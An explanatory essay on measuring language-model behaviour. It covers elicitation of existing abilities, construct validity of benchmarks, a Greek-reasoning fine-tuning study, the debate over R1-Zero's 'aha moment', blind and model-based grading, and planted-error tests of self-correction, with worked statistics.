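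Suppose a later model is good at finding security holes in software. If training added this ability, withholding the model keeps the ability from attackers, at least for a while. If the earlier model already had the ability and training only made it easier to elicit, withholding the later model protects much less, and nobody can take back the earlier model's weights if they are public. The safety tests on the earlier model must then also have missed the ability, so its evaluators should repeat them with better prompts and more attempts, and should doubt their results for other models tested the same way.

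An ability the model already has can still be hard to use. If one attempt in 1,000 works, an expert can often pick it out, but a novice usually can't. Training that makes a dangerous ability reliable can therefore increase the risk a great deal without adding a new ability. A safety team should ask what a plausible attacker could have got from the earlier model with their own skills and budget.

For a customer, the difference is mostly cost. If one extra sentence brings A up to B's level, adding it may be cheaper than switching to B. Power sampling is a much worse deal because it uses nine times the tokens, and running two models together to imitate one of them makes no sense outside research.

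The distinction also matters to a developer deciding what to train next, because training that only surfaces abilities the model already has should stop producing gains once the model shows them reliably. Further gains probably require different problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend problems that the model fails on a single attempt but solves within many, and suggest choosing them again as the model improves.

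## Testing the claimed behaviour directly

Nobody has yet observed whether model B checks its answers more than model A does, and the benchmark is poorly suited to finding out. After the audit, A had 64 real failures on the 460 sound questions. Suppose a quarter of them were slips that a careful check would catch, and the rest came from missing knowledge. If B caught all 16 slips, its score would rise by only 3.5 points. With a standard error of 1.3 points, a gain of that size would go undetected about one time in four. A test containing only mistakes that checking can catch would show the same change far more clearly.

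### Defining the behaviour first

Many benchmarks are vague about what they measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured that ability, and 16% used statistical tests or error estimates to compare models. These percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper.

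GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is one of the better cases. Its makers present it as a test of informal reasoning, but solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a higher score could come from fewer multiplication errors. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but ask for more argument before anyone treats its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

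They recommend giving a precise definition and, where a term is contested, saying what doesn't count. For B, a usable definition would be that after writing a mistake, and without being told to check, the model replaces it with a correct result before finishing. Writing "let me check" or repeating the same answer doesn't count.

A good definition also suggests more than one measurement. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two conditions from psychology. Measures of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from measures of something else (discriminant validity). If B really corrects itself more, it should repair more of its own mistakes and more of those an evaluator plants. The difference should remain when the evaluator compares answers of equal length.

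The developer should then write down which result would count against the claim before running any tests. Otherwise, someone could interpret almost any result as support for it. For example, if B repairs no more mistakes than A, someone can still say that B checks its work more subtly.

### A change that accuracy did not show

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* shows how much a general score can miss. Two researchers at the Athens company Sophea AI wanted models to reason in Greek when the question is in Greek, so that Greek speakers could follow and correct the reasoning. They fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA on data that included about 59,000 worked solutions in Greek.

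Accuracy hardly moved. On a 1,000-question Greek test, the best of 15 fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scored 76.5, and the original scored 77.2. The researchers blamed their data and built five more training sets, none of which helped. Then they trained one version three times, changing only the training seed:

| Seed | Accuracy | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Greek share of the reasoning |
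|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 100% |

The best and worst seeds were 7.7 points apart. The largest effect of any change in data or recipe was 6.9 points, and it was credible only because it came from averages over 15 training runs.

The language of the reasoning changed almost completely. None of 1,000 solutions by the original model reached the researchers' threshold of 90% Greek letters, while the four models they released reached it on 97.4% to 98.1% of questions. The typical length of the reasoning was also steady across the three seeds, at 132 to 152 words, compared with about 1,000 for the original model. The researchers note that length is the better evidence of stability, because a share already at 100% has little room to vary.

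Some behaviour was as unstable as accuracy. The share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41% across runs, so a single run would not have given a reliable estimate. The study also does not show that accuracy stayed the same. On the full test of 5,156 questions, the released Qwen model scored 6.9 points below the original. The training itself may lower accuracy, or this run may have had an unlucky seed.

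The result also depended on how the behaviour was defined. When the prompt told an early version of the Qwen model to reason in English, it still reasoned in Greek on all 1,000 questions. After retraining on matched Greek and English examples, it followed the instruction on 44.8% of the questions. OpenAI's model did so on 62.5%, and the two NVIDIA models never did. All four models reason in the language of the question, but none reliably switches to English when told to.

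Before a later round of reinforcement learning on the Qwen model, the researchers set thresholds for what they would claim. They would claim success on format only if the share of answers without the final line fell from 24% to below 10%. They would treat a rise of less than 5 points in obedience to the instruction to reason in English as no effect, and would call obedience trainable only if it rose by at least 15 points and reached 60%.

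Training with the basic reward reduced the share of answers missing the final line to 2.5%. A reward for following the instruction raised obedience by 9.1 points, to 53.9%, which the researchers reported as a response below their threshold. A control model trained with random rewards barely changed on either measure. Accuracy rose by about 3.5 points, but the researchers drew no conclusion from this because variation between seeds could produce a gain that large. They used only one seed for each reward, but all three models trained with real rewards omitted the final line in at most 5.6% of answers, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the drop in missing lines.

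Measures of behaviour need controls as much as benchmark scores do. The researchers once believed that fine-tuning had made the model's reasoning 29 times less repetitive, but their measure mostly reflected that the reasoning was shorter. After that, they redefined or dropped any measure that correlated strongly with length.

### The "aha moment"

People can also read too much into a striking change in what a model writes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes such a change in R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, rewarding correct answers and a set format. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in the model's output. In one solution the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. DeepSeek took this behaviour as a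 sign that the model had developed self-reflection on its own.

The gain in accuracy is far too large to be noise. Other researchers disputed whether the reflection was new and whether it explained the gain.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model from which DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero. The base model already produced remarks such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, so training had increased a behaviour that was already there. Researchers at Essential AI found similar evidence in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). They planted errors in written reasoning, and a 7-billion-parameter model could recover from some of them after pre-training alone.

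Liu and colleagues also sampled 100 answers to each of a set of questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, and compared the answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly found that changes of direction mid-solution are rare and usually go with lower accuracy. But a model may reflect mainly when its solution has already gone wrong, just as people who see a doctor are less healthy on average than people who don't. These comparisons therefore show that reflection doesn't guarantee a right answer, but they can't show that it is useless.

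In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that the behaviour is useful, because they changed it and observed the effect. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, on the number game Countdown. For example, a player might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check results and abandon failing approaches, while Llama rarely did.

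The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on examples that contained this behaviour and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched Qwen, even when every example solution was wrong. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text gave no improvement. A habit of checking therefore seems to help a model learn from reinforcement learning, but the model may need the habit before that training starts.

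Counting words would have been a misleading way to track Qwen's checking in this experiment. Early on, Qwen wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on any of them.

The word "wait" is an equally poor measure. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that hardly used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of the 18 models still hardly used it. In the Olmo 3 family, the word became common during a late stage of pre-training, when the developers added written reasoning to the data. It is partly a stylistic habit that models pick up from text, like the opening "Alright" that recovered part of another model's gain.

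It still carries some information. Kou and colleagues gave an Olmo 3 model partial solutions, some correct and some with an arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences:

| Partial solution | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| With an error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| Without an error | 19.9% | 25.4% |

After training, the model wrote "wait" much more often after errors and slightly more often after correct steps, so it had become better at telling the two apart. Someone who looked only at the first row would have overstated the improvement. The test also doesn't check what follows the word, and a model can write "wait" and then repeat its mistake.

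### Users' impressions and blind grading

People who work with a model every day see behaviour that no benchmark covers. In early 2025, the founder of a start-up that uses language models to find security holes in software reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had clearly improved the company's product in mid-2024. Almost every major model since then had scored higher on public benchmarks, but apart from two small improvements, none had made a noticeable difference to the company's own tests or to the number of bugs its developers found. Founders in other industries had told him similar stories.

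The company's own tests supported this impression, and someone else working on the same problem replied that they had seen the same pattern. That person wasn't sure whether the newer reasoning models lacked the ability or needed different prompts, which their team had not yet worked out. A company that has tuned its prompts to an old model will tend to underrate a new one. Someone else pointed to a private set of questions on which newer models did rank higher, which is evidence against the suspicion that developers had merely trained on public tests. A Google DeepMind employee wrote that Google DeepMind works to keep test questions out of its training data but does tune its models towards well-known benchmarks, and that these benchmarks had become worse predictors of usefulness.

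Most likely, the models had improved at short, self-contained questions and much less at that company's job, at least with its existing prompts. The episode is old for this field and is not evidence about current models. It does show why a developer should ask users about specific tasks, since "it feels no better" might mean that the model has not improved, that it has improved at something else, or that the user has not found out how to use it.

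Users also know which model they are using, and someone who has just read that B checks its own work will notice every time it does. A blind trial removes this influence. Users submit tasks from their normal work, a program sends each task to both models or to one chosen at random, and people grade the results without seeing the model's name. Graders should see only the finished work, because phrases such as "let me verify" could identify B. Unlike a test with planted errors, such a trial tests whether the change is useful in practice. It needs a fair number of tasks, though, because even if graders prefer B on 60 tasks out of 100 and A on 40, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.06.

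Developers often save money by using another language model as the grader. Kou and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with a blind audit of 60 sentences from Olmo 3's mathematical solutions, some from before reinforcement learning and some from after. A panel with PhD-level training decided which sentences revised an earlier step:

| Grader | Revisions before training | Revisions after training |
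|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| First model | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Second model | 1.5% | 12.9% |

A developer using the first model's grades would have reported that revision had halved, when according to the panel it had become much more common. The second model's results were close to the panel's. The percentages are rough because they come from only 60 sentences, but they are a good reason to check a model's grading against blind human grading before relying on it.

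### Planting errors

An evaluator who plants errors knows exactly where each mistake is, whereas even good graders can have trouble locating mistakes. The evaluator also has to choose where to plant them, because placement can change the result. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), a model corrects the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it appears in the user's message, but leaves it and stops when it appears at the start of the model's own answer. A test of self-correction therefore has to put the mistake in the model's own answer, which an outsider can do only if the model's interface allows it.

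A model that can correct planted errors may not be able to correct its own. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that models can recover from planted errors without being told to check, but often miss simple ones, and it warns that planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models to correct planted errors and found that this helped little with the errors the models made themselves. The models often repeated their own errors even after noticing them. This experiment was on training, so it is only indirect evidence about testing, but it is a good reason to include real mistakes in a test as well. *Self-Correction Bench* does so with a set of solutions containing errors that language models made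 without interference.

An evaluator can also compare a model's first answer with its final one. *First Try Matters* (2025) fine-tuned models on solutions with varying amounts of reflection and found that training on more reflection mainly made the first answer more accurate and did little to help models correct wrong first answers. If B's training had the same effect, B could write more checks and score higher even though the checks didn't cause the gain.

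### What A and B do with 400 planted errors

Suppose B's developer takes 400 correct solutions, inserts one mistake in each, and has each model continue from just after the mistake. The developer states in advance that a lead of less than 10 points for B would count against the claim. A program compares the final answers with the answer key, and graders who don't know which model wrote which solution read a sample to confirm that the models corrected the mistake.

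A repairs 31% of the mistakes and B repairs 58%. The standard error of the difference, using the unpaired formula, is:

SE = √(0.31 × 0.69/400 + 0.58 × 0.42/400) = 3.4 points

B's lead of 27 points is therefore about eight standard errors, with a 95% interval from about 20 to 34 points. The benchmark lead was 1.4 standard errors before the audit and about 1.0 after it. Both models also continue the 400 original solutions, without the mistakes, and each spoils eight of them (2%), which suggests that B's lead doesn't come simply from changing more of everything.

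When the developer tells A to check its work, A repairs 52%. That closes 21 points of the 27-point gap, so A could already do most of what B does with one extra sentence in the prompt. B's remaining 6-point lead has a standard error of 3.5 points, too uncertain to show that B does anything A can't do when told. The developer should also give B the same instruction.

The large difference on planted errors is hard to reconcile with the small one on the benchmark unless many of A's benchmark failures differ from the planted errors. If B had repaired an extra 27% of A's 64 benchmark failures, it would have gained about 17 questions. Its net gain was six, although the margin of error barely includes 17. Some of those failures presumably came from missing knowledge, and the planted mistakes may have been easier to spot than A's own. To find out, the developer could collect wrong solutions written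 by A and B, cut each one off just after its first mistake, and have the model that wrote it continue.
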